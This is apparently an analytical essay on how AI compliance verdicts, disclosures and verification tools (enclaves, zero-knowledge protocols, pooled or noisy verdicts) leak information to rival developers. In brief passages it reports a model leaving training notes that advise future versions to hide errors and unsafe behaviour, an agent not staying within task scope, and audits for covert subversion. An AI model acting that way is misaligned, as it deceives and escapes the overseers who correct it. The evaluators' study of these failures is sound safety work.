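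Regulators can respond to silence more gently, by asking questions. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, so companies with an innocent explanation had a chance to give it first.

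### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act also requires a report whose due date depends on a company's training plans. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Under the current text on the Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will.

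A provider may learn that its model will cross the compute threshold well before the model is finished. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the reasoning in the Act's preamble that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the computing resources upfront. The law firm Freshfields notes that the provider must include information such as the estimated amount of compute in its notice, which may be due before training ends if the provider can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold. The Commission may therefore receive early, dated evidence of a developer's plans.

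Rivals don't see these notices. Providers submit them through a confidential platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. But Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information.

The Commission appears not to have published this list by the end of November 2026. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, based on an internal document, that the Commission had given lower priority to a related task, setting the criteria for designating a model as one "with systemic risk". That may indicate how urgent the Commission considers this part of the Act, but it is still required to publish the list.

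An entry on the list would probably reveal little about capability, because the leading developers passed 10²⁵ operations some years ago, but its date could reveal more. If the Commission added a model soon after receiving the notice, rivals might learn of a training run still under way, whereas they would learn almost nothing new if it waited until the provider had released the model.

Rivals would also find it hard to interpret a model's absence from the list. The model might be below the threshold, the Commission might be withholding its name to protect a trade secret, or the provider might have persuaded the Commission that the model presents no systemic risk, as Article 52 allows.

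The list might also give rivals relatively few dates to connect. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines treat anything the original provider later does to a model, including fine-tuning, as part of that model's lifecycle. Successive versions built on one pretraining run would therefore presumably share one entry.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

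Developers sometimes reveal such dates themselves. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offered this and other voluntary measures as first steps towards the legislation he proposed. He said the company wanted better security and alignment, no incident had prompted the decision, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

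Rivals could learn from Anthropic's announcement of a six-week delay that it had planned to start this training run in November and would not have a model from it until some time after January. The announcement was not a compliance verdict, because it came from Anthropic and not from an intermediary. According to WPXI, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, for example, the delay would use up half of it.

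Rivals could also combine this with other disclosures. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had mentioned the delay on 26 October in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public. Anthropic wrote there that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. An attentive rival would therefore have known about the delay five weeks before the essay gave the months.

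More details came out with the essay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, smaller research projects continued, but the company had postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of another during testing. By saying it was holding these models back, Anthropic also confirmed that they existed.

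Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify any of these dates. Nobody outside the company saw the original November plan, and nobody will see when pretraining begins. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The objection is sound, but the same uncertainty limits what rivals can do with the information. If an intermediary confirmed the delay, rivals would be more reassured and could also plan around it more confidently.

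If Anthropic announces nothing in January, rivals may assume that pretraining has started. But they can't be sure unless they know that the company would have announced an extension.

Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety, security and alignment work may go ahead. The Argentine newspaper La Nación describes the measure as a checkpoint to stop automated AI research from accelerating without human supervision. Tech Trenches complains that the essay does not mention anyone checking that Anthropic observes the waiting period, or publishing a log of which computing jobs used the new model.

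Publishing a log would answer that complaint, but it would also show rivals when Anthropic finished each model. An intermediary could read the log privately and report only whether Anthropic had waited. But if the intermediary reported as soon as each 14-day waiting period ended, a pass on 30 June would still reveal that Anthropic had finished training a frontier model on 16 June.

A quarterly verdict covering every waiting period would hide the day training ended. It would also hide whether Anthropic had trained a new frontier model at all, provided the intermediary reported a pass for quarters without one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. If the intermediary still reported at the end of each wait, rivals would learn of a new model two or three months after training ended, but they could count back to the exact day.

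## What do the choice of threshold and the scope of a check reveal?

Even a verdict without a date depends on the parties' choices about which abilities to test, where to set each limit and which models to include. A rival who understands why people make such choices can learn from them before the first result arrives.

Suppose the agreement lets A or B ask for an extra test of whether its newest model can carry out cyberattacks without human help. B thinks there is a 10% chance that A's model is close to this ability. It expects A to request the test 80% of the time if the model is close, but only 5% of the time if it is not. When A makes the request, B's estimate rises to

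(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%.

If the model then passes, B knows that it can't yet carry out such attacks, but B may still believe that A is close.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, says third-party assessments are particularly valuable for models that are approaching or have reached capability thresholds. A competitor who hears that a developer has brought in outside testers can therefore take this as a hint that the developer's next model may be near or past such a threshold.

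A new promise can point to a new activity. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research would serve little purpose if its models couldn't speed up that research. Asking for an exemption can also reveal a plan. If A asks to exclude models used only for chip design from the limit of 0.70, B will suspect that A wants to train one. But lawyers also ask for exemptions that their clients never use, and the more often they do, the less B can learn from each request.

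### Where the limit falls

The average leak from a verdict depends on how evenly the limit divides B's twelve values for A's best model.

| Limit on log-perplexity | Values that pass | Values that fail | Average leak in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 11 | 1 | 0.414 |
| 0.70 | 8 | 4 | 0.918 |
| 0.72 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.74 | 4 | 8 | 0.918 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A limit of 0.72 leaks the most because B has no idea which verdict to expect. At 0.60 the leak is exactly zero only because we assumed that B has ruled out every value below 0.66. A real rival would keep a little doubt. If it thought a fail had a 1% chance, the verdict would leak 0.08 bits on average, though a fail would leak 6.64 bits.

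If A and B choose a distant limit, they only delay the leak. A limit of 0.60 doesn't constrain A today, and by the time it does, B will be unsure whether A will pass. If B later thinks A is equally likely to be at any of the twelve values from 0.56 to 0.67, a limit of 0.60 will leave eight passing values and four failing ones, just as 0.70 does now.

Negotiating the limit can reveal more than checking compliance with it. Suppose B assumes that A would reject any limit its best model already breaks and accept any other. If A refuses 0.74 and then accepts 0.70, B concludes that A's best model is at 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 or 0.73. B has gained 1.585 bits before the intermediary examines anything, and will learn nothing more from the first pass at 0.70. A might instead have refused 0.74 because it expects to cross that value next month, in which case B has learned about a plan. The intermediary could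 hide the refusal by collecting each side's terms privately and announcing only the final limit.

Pachocki's proposal named no first limit, so rivals had no number from which to infer OpenAI's position. They had little need for one because, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI's chart included the next internal model after GPT-6.2 and showed a further gap between the two.

### OpenAI's warnings about Astra

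In August and September 2026, OpenAI publicly compared an unreleased model with a threshold several times. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets risk levels for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each level requires. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit severe, previously unknown flaws in real-world software or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets. OpenAI made these classifications itself, but a competitor can reason from them much as it would from an intermediary's verdict on compliance with a limit.

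On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) notes that OpenAI had classified earlier systems at the lower level, High.

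A competitor could infer that by early August OpenAI had a version of Astra complete enough to test, and that the test results were no longer a clear "no". It could also expect a launch, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working to make Astra generally available. The launch might be delayed, since Reuters also reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

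The competitor could not tell whether Astra had actually crossed the threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise reported only that OpenAI could not rule this out. Such a warning reveals less when the developer is cautious enough to issue it for many models that are not Critical. If a competitor had put the chance that the model was Critical at 10%, and expected OpenAI to issue the warning for every Critical model and for 20% of the others, its estimate would rise to 36%. If it expected OpenAI to issue the warning for half of the others, its estimate would rise to only 18%.

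OpenAI returned to the subject on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which refers to "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold. Competitors learned mainly that the concern remained after eleven more days.

On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a suitably equipped Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. Competitors now knew that Astra had at least this level of ability, and that a model could reach it with methods and computing power available in 2026.

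The same announcement revealed details about the product's release and limitations. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said a broadly available version was coming soon but declined to give a time frame. It warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A rival selling agents for long tasks could infer which uses of Astra might leave some of OpenAI's customers dissatisfied.

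Rollout began on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Competitors with access could then test Astra directly, but many still had to rely on what OpenAI had published about the restricted cyber tools. The vague statement of 7 August had given rivals 27 days' notice, while the formal classification came only two days before the launch.

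### The reason for a fail

By late September OpenAI was close to releasing a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company's reason was that the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

From news of the shelving alone, competitors would have learned that OpenAI had a successor almost ready and that they would not face it in October. From the reason, they could also learn what kind of failure had stopped it. If a competitor had considered eight kinds of safety failure equally likely, learning which one had occurred would provide log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, while a binary report can leak at most one bit on average.

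Competitors could also use the reason to look for the same fault in their own agents, which would make everyone safer. If an intermediary had reported only that GPT-6.1 Astra failed its release check, OpenAI would have revealed less, but other developers would not have been warned about the fault.

### What OpenAI's first assessments cover

OpenAI published a good deal about the scope of the four assessments it agreed in November. As Mowshowitz quotes the announcement, Apollo will assess four claims:

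- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. Reinforcement learning is the later training stage in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

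Readers can draw further conclusions from these descriptions, but some of the conclusions are much safer than others.

| What OpenAI announced | What a reader might infer | Why the inference could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| METR will sample checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run to date | OpenAI has scaled up this kind of training and the run is well advanced or complete | It follows almost directly, though the size of the increase is unknown |
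| Apollo will check for subversion during internal use | OpenAI suspects that its models have attempted it | Apollo had already studied related behaviour with OpenAI |
| METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed | A broader survey would have found something embarrassing | Staff time, security or cost could explain it |
| A follow-on study by Transluce in early 2027 will cover release decisions | OpenAI expects to decide on a release around then | The study could look at past decisions |

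A question about subversion would have revealed little anyway, because the suspicion behind it was already public. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already published an example of GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour.

The reference to the largest run is more useful to competitors. It gives no compute figure or product name, but it ranks the run above every earlier one. If OpenAI announces an assessment of a new "largest run to date" next year, competitors will know that it has scaled up again. OpenAI could have described the run only as one it had agreed on with METR, but then readers couldn't have told whether METR was examining the run that mattered most.

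In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI says the most useful reports specify which claim an evaluation was designed to test. Readers need to know the scope of a check to interpret a pass, because a developer could pass by submitting only its safest model.

The parties can withhold some details of a check's scope. Apollo's access extends only to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News, and a full list of those models and periods could expose OpenAI's unreleased work. The scope of METR's second assessment, which will test OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported on the agreements. That delay isn't enough to infer trouble, since negotiations over a broad assessment can take time for ordinary reasons.

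### Redactions in METR's Anthropic report

Readers may also guess at what is missing from a published report. From August to October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

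Even the public version helped competitors estimate how often Anthropic finishes a model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR referred to three unreleased models, whose training runs were completed in July, August to September, and September to October. A competitor could count three completed runs in about four months, but could not tell how much each model cost to train or how much new pretraining it involved.

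Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

The published conclusions still narrow down what that roadmap contains. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought that a majority of it probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. This would help a competitor choose between a bigger computer and better research agents, even without the redacted evidence. METR also reviewed non-public data and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating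 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The commentator Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, strongly suspects that the unredacted report contains perplexity scores for Anthropic's models. Calvin says that he has no private information and is reasoning only that METR would naturally examine perplexity. His guess is plausible because METR's summary of the data it received includes the historical strength of Anthropic's models in pretraining, but other measures would fit that description too. Even if Calvin is right, competitors have learned only that a score exists, which they could have assumed already, and they still don't know what it is.

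METR can discourage such guesses by describing what is missing. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato listed the kinds of material it had redacted, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. The Anthropic report has a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss. But METR acknowledges in the German version, published by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the information they are meant to protect.

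### How closely does perplexity track capability?

The discussion so far assumes that B wants to know A's log-perplexity. In practice, B probably cares more about what A's finished products can do, and log-perplexity is only a proxy for that.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November 2026), Ivanov and his collaborators estimated how imprecise this proxy is. They studied 19 reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They measured each base model's log-perplexity, adjusting for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. They then fitted a linear formula to predict each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date.

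A model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher at the same log-perplexity. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so scores at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when the researchers measured perplexity on web text instead of code.

If the same trend holds for A, a pass at 0.70 would therefore reveal less to B about A's products each year, and would also restrain A less. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, again assuming the result transfers.

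He is unsure that it does. The leading companies keep their weights private, and under a cap they would put more effort into reinforcement learning and other post-training work, so the past may be a poor guide. The sample is small, and the researchers left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on their machine. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models could change the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

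OpenAI's history suggests the gap can be larger. Mowshowitz observes that the perplexity of OpenAI's base models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the finished products improved greatly. A competitor who saw only verdicts on perplexity in those years could have missed most of OpenAI's progress. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data.

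The verdict reveals information about A's products only indirectly, and a loose proxy also makes it reveal less. Suppose B thinks A's product has some dangerous ability with 80% probability if the base model's log-perplexity is below 0.70, and with 20% probability otherwise. The verdict still leaks 0.918 bits about log-perplexity but only 0.249 bits about the ability.

This protects A's secrets but weakens B's assurance, and the proxy can even mislead B. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, because it gives the letter zero probability. Such a model could be extremely capable and would still easily pass at 0.70.

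### The same tests for everyone

If the parties apply one standard list of tests to every developer, whether or not a test seems relevant, the choice of test reveals nothing about A. In the cyberattack example, B's estimate would stay at 10% until the result arrived. OpenAI has adopted a similar policy internally, saying in a post on cyber resilience that it is planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level. Outsiders who know this learn nothing from hearing that OpenAI has tested a new model for High capabilities, though they can still learn from the result.

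Exemptions could follow the same principle. If every developer may exclude models used only for chip design, A doesn't have to request an exemption. But developers who would never have requested one may start to use it.

Testing every developer for everything would take up assessors' time with irrelevant tests, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can run rigorous and secure assessments. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each of twenty independent tests wrongly fails a compliant developer 1% of the time, that developer has an 18% chance of failing at least one. Publishing all twenty results could leak up to 20 bits. The intermediary could combine them into a single pass or fail, which can leak at most one bit on average, but after a fail B would not know which tests the developer had failed.

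Additions to the list can also give hints. If A proposes a new test, B will wonder what A saw that prompted it. The parties could revise the list only once a year and let the intermediary propose every change, but then the list would adapt slowly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki concedes OpenAI may not be testing for the new abilities he expects just below 0.70. To catch such surprises, the intermediary would need permission to run extra tests without announcing them. B would then have to trust the intermediary to choose the right tests, because B would never learn which ones A had taken.

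## Can cryptography, secure hardware, pooling or noise remove the leak?

Cryptography or tamper-resistant chips could replace some of the trust that B places in an intermediary. Either can check a claim about A's models without showing anyone the models, the test results or the training logs. But B still has to receive the verdict, and can infer as much from it as from the same verdict given by an honest inspector.

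The parties can reveal less than each developer's verdict only by changing what the intermediary reports. It could give one combined verdict for several developers, or occasionally give a wrong verdict on purpose. Both reduce what B learns about A, but they make it harder to hold A to its promise.

### Proving a statement and nothing else

The usual way to prove that a number is not prime is to write down its factors, which reveals them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such proofs depend on randomness and interaction, and they illustrate the idea with marbles.

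Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs to inspect. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If the totals match, he accepts that the bags matched. He learns almost nothing else about the bags, because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

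If the bags differed, Alice could rig one pair of buckets to make up the difference, but Bob would leave that pair until last only one time in ten. Two rounds with new buckets would cut her chance of going undetected to 1%.

Suppose A used a zero-knowledge proof to show that its best model's log-perplexity was at least 0.70. B would learn nothing about the model's weights, design or training data. But B would still gain 0.585 bits, the same as from an ordinary pass, because the leak comes from the verdict itself.

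### Red light, green light

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector who measured a nuclear warhead's radiation directly would learn classified information about its design. One solution is an information barrier, an instrument that takes the full measurement but shows the inspector only a green or red light. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* explains that the instrument compares the classified results with unclassified thresholds, so the outcome is unclassified.

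Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency took this approach in their Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. According to Glaser and colleagues, it confirmed only that plutonium was present, that its mass was at least a set minimum, and that its mix of isotopes was within limits. The isotope test required a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. An inspector who saw a green light could conclude only that the item met thresholds that were not secret.

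Negotiators can set a minimum mass well below what a real warhead contains, so that everyone expects a pass and learns little from it. AI developers would find this hard to copy, because a capability limit that they are all sure to stay under doesn't restrain any of them.

A low threshold also has a drawback in arms control. Glaser and colleagues point out that once the thresholds are fixed, the host country knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warhead contained 4 kilograms of plutonium and the minimum were 2 kilograms. The host could remove almost half the plutonium and still get a green light.

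Both sides also have to trust the instrument. The host needs to know that the instrument can't reveal classified data, and the inspector needs to know that its light reflects a real measurement. Glaser and colleagues argue that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and make both kinds of assurance harder to get.

### Detectors that start partly full

Glaser, Barak and Goldston therefore designed an inspection that never records the secret in the first place. They published it in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It compares the item under inspection with a template, a warhead that the inspector has good reason to believe is genuine, for instance because she chose it at random from a deployment site. An earlier conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification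 Without Information Barrier*, sets out the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a reference count, such as 1,000. This is the most that a detector would record if nothing stood in the neutron beam.
2. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions that she wants to measure.
3. The host, who knows the warhead's design, calculates how many neutrons each detector will record. If the answer for one position is 400, the host secretly preloads two detectors with a count of 600 each.
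4. The inspector chooses which of the two detectors to use on the template and which to use on the test item.
5. After the exposure, she reads the total on each detector.

If both items are genuine, every detector ends with a count of about 1,000. The inspector knew that number before she began, so she learns nothing about the 400. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, and have no electronics for either side to tamper with.

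Random variation could still reveal the secret. Neutron counts typically vary by about the square root of their average. If the preload were exactly 600 every time, repeated readings would vary by about √400 = 20, and the inspector could work back from that to 400. The host therefore has to make the preload vary randomly in the same way, so that the total varies by about √1,000 ≈ 32 however many neutrons the warhead lets through.

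A host with a fake might preload the two detectors differently to make the fake look genuine, but doesn't know where the inspector will put each detector. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations of a non-nuclear object, replacing its tungsten rings with lead to represent a fake. They set the test to wrongly flag 5% of genuine items. With 60 to 65 detectors, it missed the fake less than 1% of the time. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later showed that they could compare objects without revealing sensitive information, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

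The protocol gives much less protection to a host who cheats. Each reading equals the reference count plus the difference between the actual and expected counts. If a fake lets through 550 neutrons instead of 400, the detector will show 1,150, and the inspector will know that the fake lets through 150 more neutrons than a genuine warhead at that position. If she later found out what the fake was made of, she could calculate the 550 and subtract 150 to get the genuine warhead's secret count of 400. Glaser and colleagues therefore guarantee confidentiality only to a host who follows the protocol.

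Even an honest host might reveal small manufacturing differences between two genuine warheads. The host can hide where those differences are by shuffling the detectors before the inspector reads them. A red light from an information barrier would reveal even less, because it would also hide the size of a discrepancy.

The warhead protocol also answers a less sensitive question than the one B asks about A. It tests whether two objects match, and the host wants everyone to believe they do. AI developers could ask some questions of this kind. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking that the code and weights being evaluated are the ones a country deploys. A pass would reveal nothing about the model's capabilities, but a fail could reveal that the developer was using another model.

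### Enclaves and sealed clusters

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a signing key. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything in memory. It then signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, so that users can check the program before they send it any data. Users still have to trust that the chip's maker and the cloud company won't collude against them.

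Trask and colleagues illustrate the use of an enclave with the "Millionaire's Problem", in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Each enters a balance, and the enclave outputs who has more and then deletes everything.

A and B could compare their log-perplexities in this way. If B's best model stood at 0.72 and the enclave reported that A's was lower, B would know that A's was one of the six values from 0.66 to 0.71. B would have gained one bit, although A's number never left the enclave. B could also find A's value by binary search, entering false values for its own model. To prevent this, the enclave would have to limit the number of comparisons or verify what each side entered.

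For larger checks, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a computing cluster that both sides help to secure. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the developer controls the surrounding room. The developer monitors every outgoing connection, blocks radio signals and checks people as they leave. Large amounts of confidential data can enter the cluster, but only small outputs, such as "compliance determinations", can leave.

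The limit on output also protects A from a dishonest test. A verifier may want to keep its questions secret so that A can't prepare for them, but then A can't be sure what they are for. A test presented as a check for dangerous behaviour might actually pass only models with more than 100 layers. Baker and colleagues point out that such a test can extract little information if it returns only pass or fail, though A would still want to limit the number of tests. The program running the tests could also restrict them, for instance by letting them use the model but not read its individual weights.

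*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would likewise reveal only the final result of an evaluation to the other side.

Current chips may not be secure enough for this. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke one of Intel's security modules with a laptop, and an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in related Intel and AMD technologies. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. A security failure could expose A's model weights, a far greater loss than the bit or so of information that B gains by inference.

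An enclave also can only check the models A puts into it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task, which might involve power sensors, whistleblowers or the tracking of chips from the factory onward.

They also discuss chips that would refuse to run any work that broke the rules. If such chips could enforce the limit of 0.70, the intermediary would have no violations to report. But B would then always know that A was not training a model below 0.70, which is what it would have learned from an unbroken series of passes.

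### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of a commercial model inside an enclave. Usually, either outside evaluators have to send their questions to the company, which might then train on them, or the company has to hand over its model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the enclave as a way to avoid both risks.

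Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. The nonprofit AVERI used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated the tests.

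In AVERI's test, the enclave released more than a verdict. The general design by Trask and colleagues sends the evaluator summary results, but AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and had its staff judge them. AVERI could therefore learn a good deal about how the model responds to dangerous requests. The public learned much less, because the technical report gives no score.

A compliance check could work the same way if AVERI acted as the intermediary and sent B only a pass or fail. The enclave would hide A's weights from AVERI and AVERI's questions from A, but it would not change how much B learns from the verdict.

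A rival might also want stronger guarantees than AVERI accepted. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the enclave's report of what software it was running. The design lets a developer hide parts of its code if the hidden parts can call only approved functions that send nothing out. But in the pilot, Google's engineers did not replace all of the company's proprietary functions with open-source ones, so this check did not cover all the code. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

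The pilot was still a large step up from a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a dataset. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a greater obstacle than the extra computing, which they estimate at less than 5%.

### One verdict for five developers

Suppose the intermediary checks A and four other developers, and reports a pass to B only if all five have kept their promises. B thinks each has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance of a pooled pass is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

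A pooled pass clears everyone, so B learns as much as it would from five separate passes. Pooling protects A only when somebody fails. B then knows that at least one of the five broke its promise, but not which. B's estimate of the chance that A did so rises from 5% to 22%, whereas a separate verdict would move it to 0% or 100%. On average, the pooled report leaks 0.114 bits about A, compared with 0.286 bits for a separate verdict.

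B would find it hard to act on that 22%. After a fail, on average about 1.1 of the five developers are violators, so retaliating against all five would punish about four that had done nothing wrong, while retaliating against none would leave any violator unpunished.

A shared penalty can deter cheating as long as the others usually comply. If A complies, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the other four will cause a fail anyway, and if A cheats, a fail is certain. But if each of the others has only a two-thirds chance of complying, the chance of a pooled fail is 80% even when A complies, so A has much less to gain from complying.

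The protection may not last either. After a pooled fail, the developers that complied would want to prove it. If four of the five published separate certificates, B could infer that the fifth had failed, by the same unravelling that makes silence informative. To prevent this, the agreement would have to forbid such certificates, which would leave honest developers under suspicion.

Pooling also requires enough members. If A and B were the only members and B had kept its promise, B would know that A had caused any fail.

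The intermediary could name violators after a pooled fail, but the two reports together would then reveal exactly what five separate verdicts reveal. It could instead approach a violator privately and name it only if the violator refused to correct the breach. That would preserve more secrecy and still put pressure on the violator, but B would have to trust the intermediary to follow up.

### Verdicts with deliberate errors

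Instead of pooling, the intermediary could roll a ten-sided die after each check and report the opposite of the truth whenever it landed on 1. A fail would then no longer prove that A had broken its promise. If B thought a pass and a fail equally likely beforehand, the leak would fall from one bit to

H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The second term is no longer zero, because knowing A's log-perplexity is not enough to know how the die landed. With B's original beliefs, in which a pass has a two-thirds chance, the leak falls from 0.918 to 0.479 bits.

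The die also gives the verdict a finite ε, the measure of privacy loss in differential privacy, whereas a truthful verdict has no finite ε. A pass is nine times as likely if A has complied as if it has not, so ε is ln 9, or about 2.2.

If B is already 95% sure that A complies, a 10% error happens to leak almost as little about A as a pool of five developers does:

| Report | Average leak about A in bits | Chance A is in breach after a pass | Chance A is in breach after a fail | Chance of a fail if A complies |
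|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, truthful verdict | 0.286 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pooled verdict on five developers | 0.114 | 0% | 22% | 19% |
| Separate verdict with 10% error | 0.115 | 0.6% | 32% | 10% |

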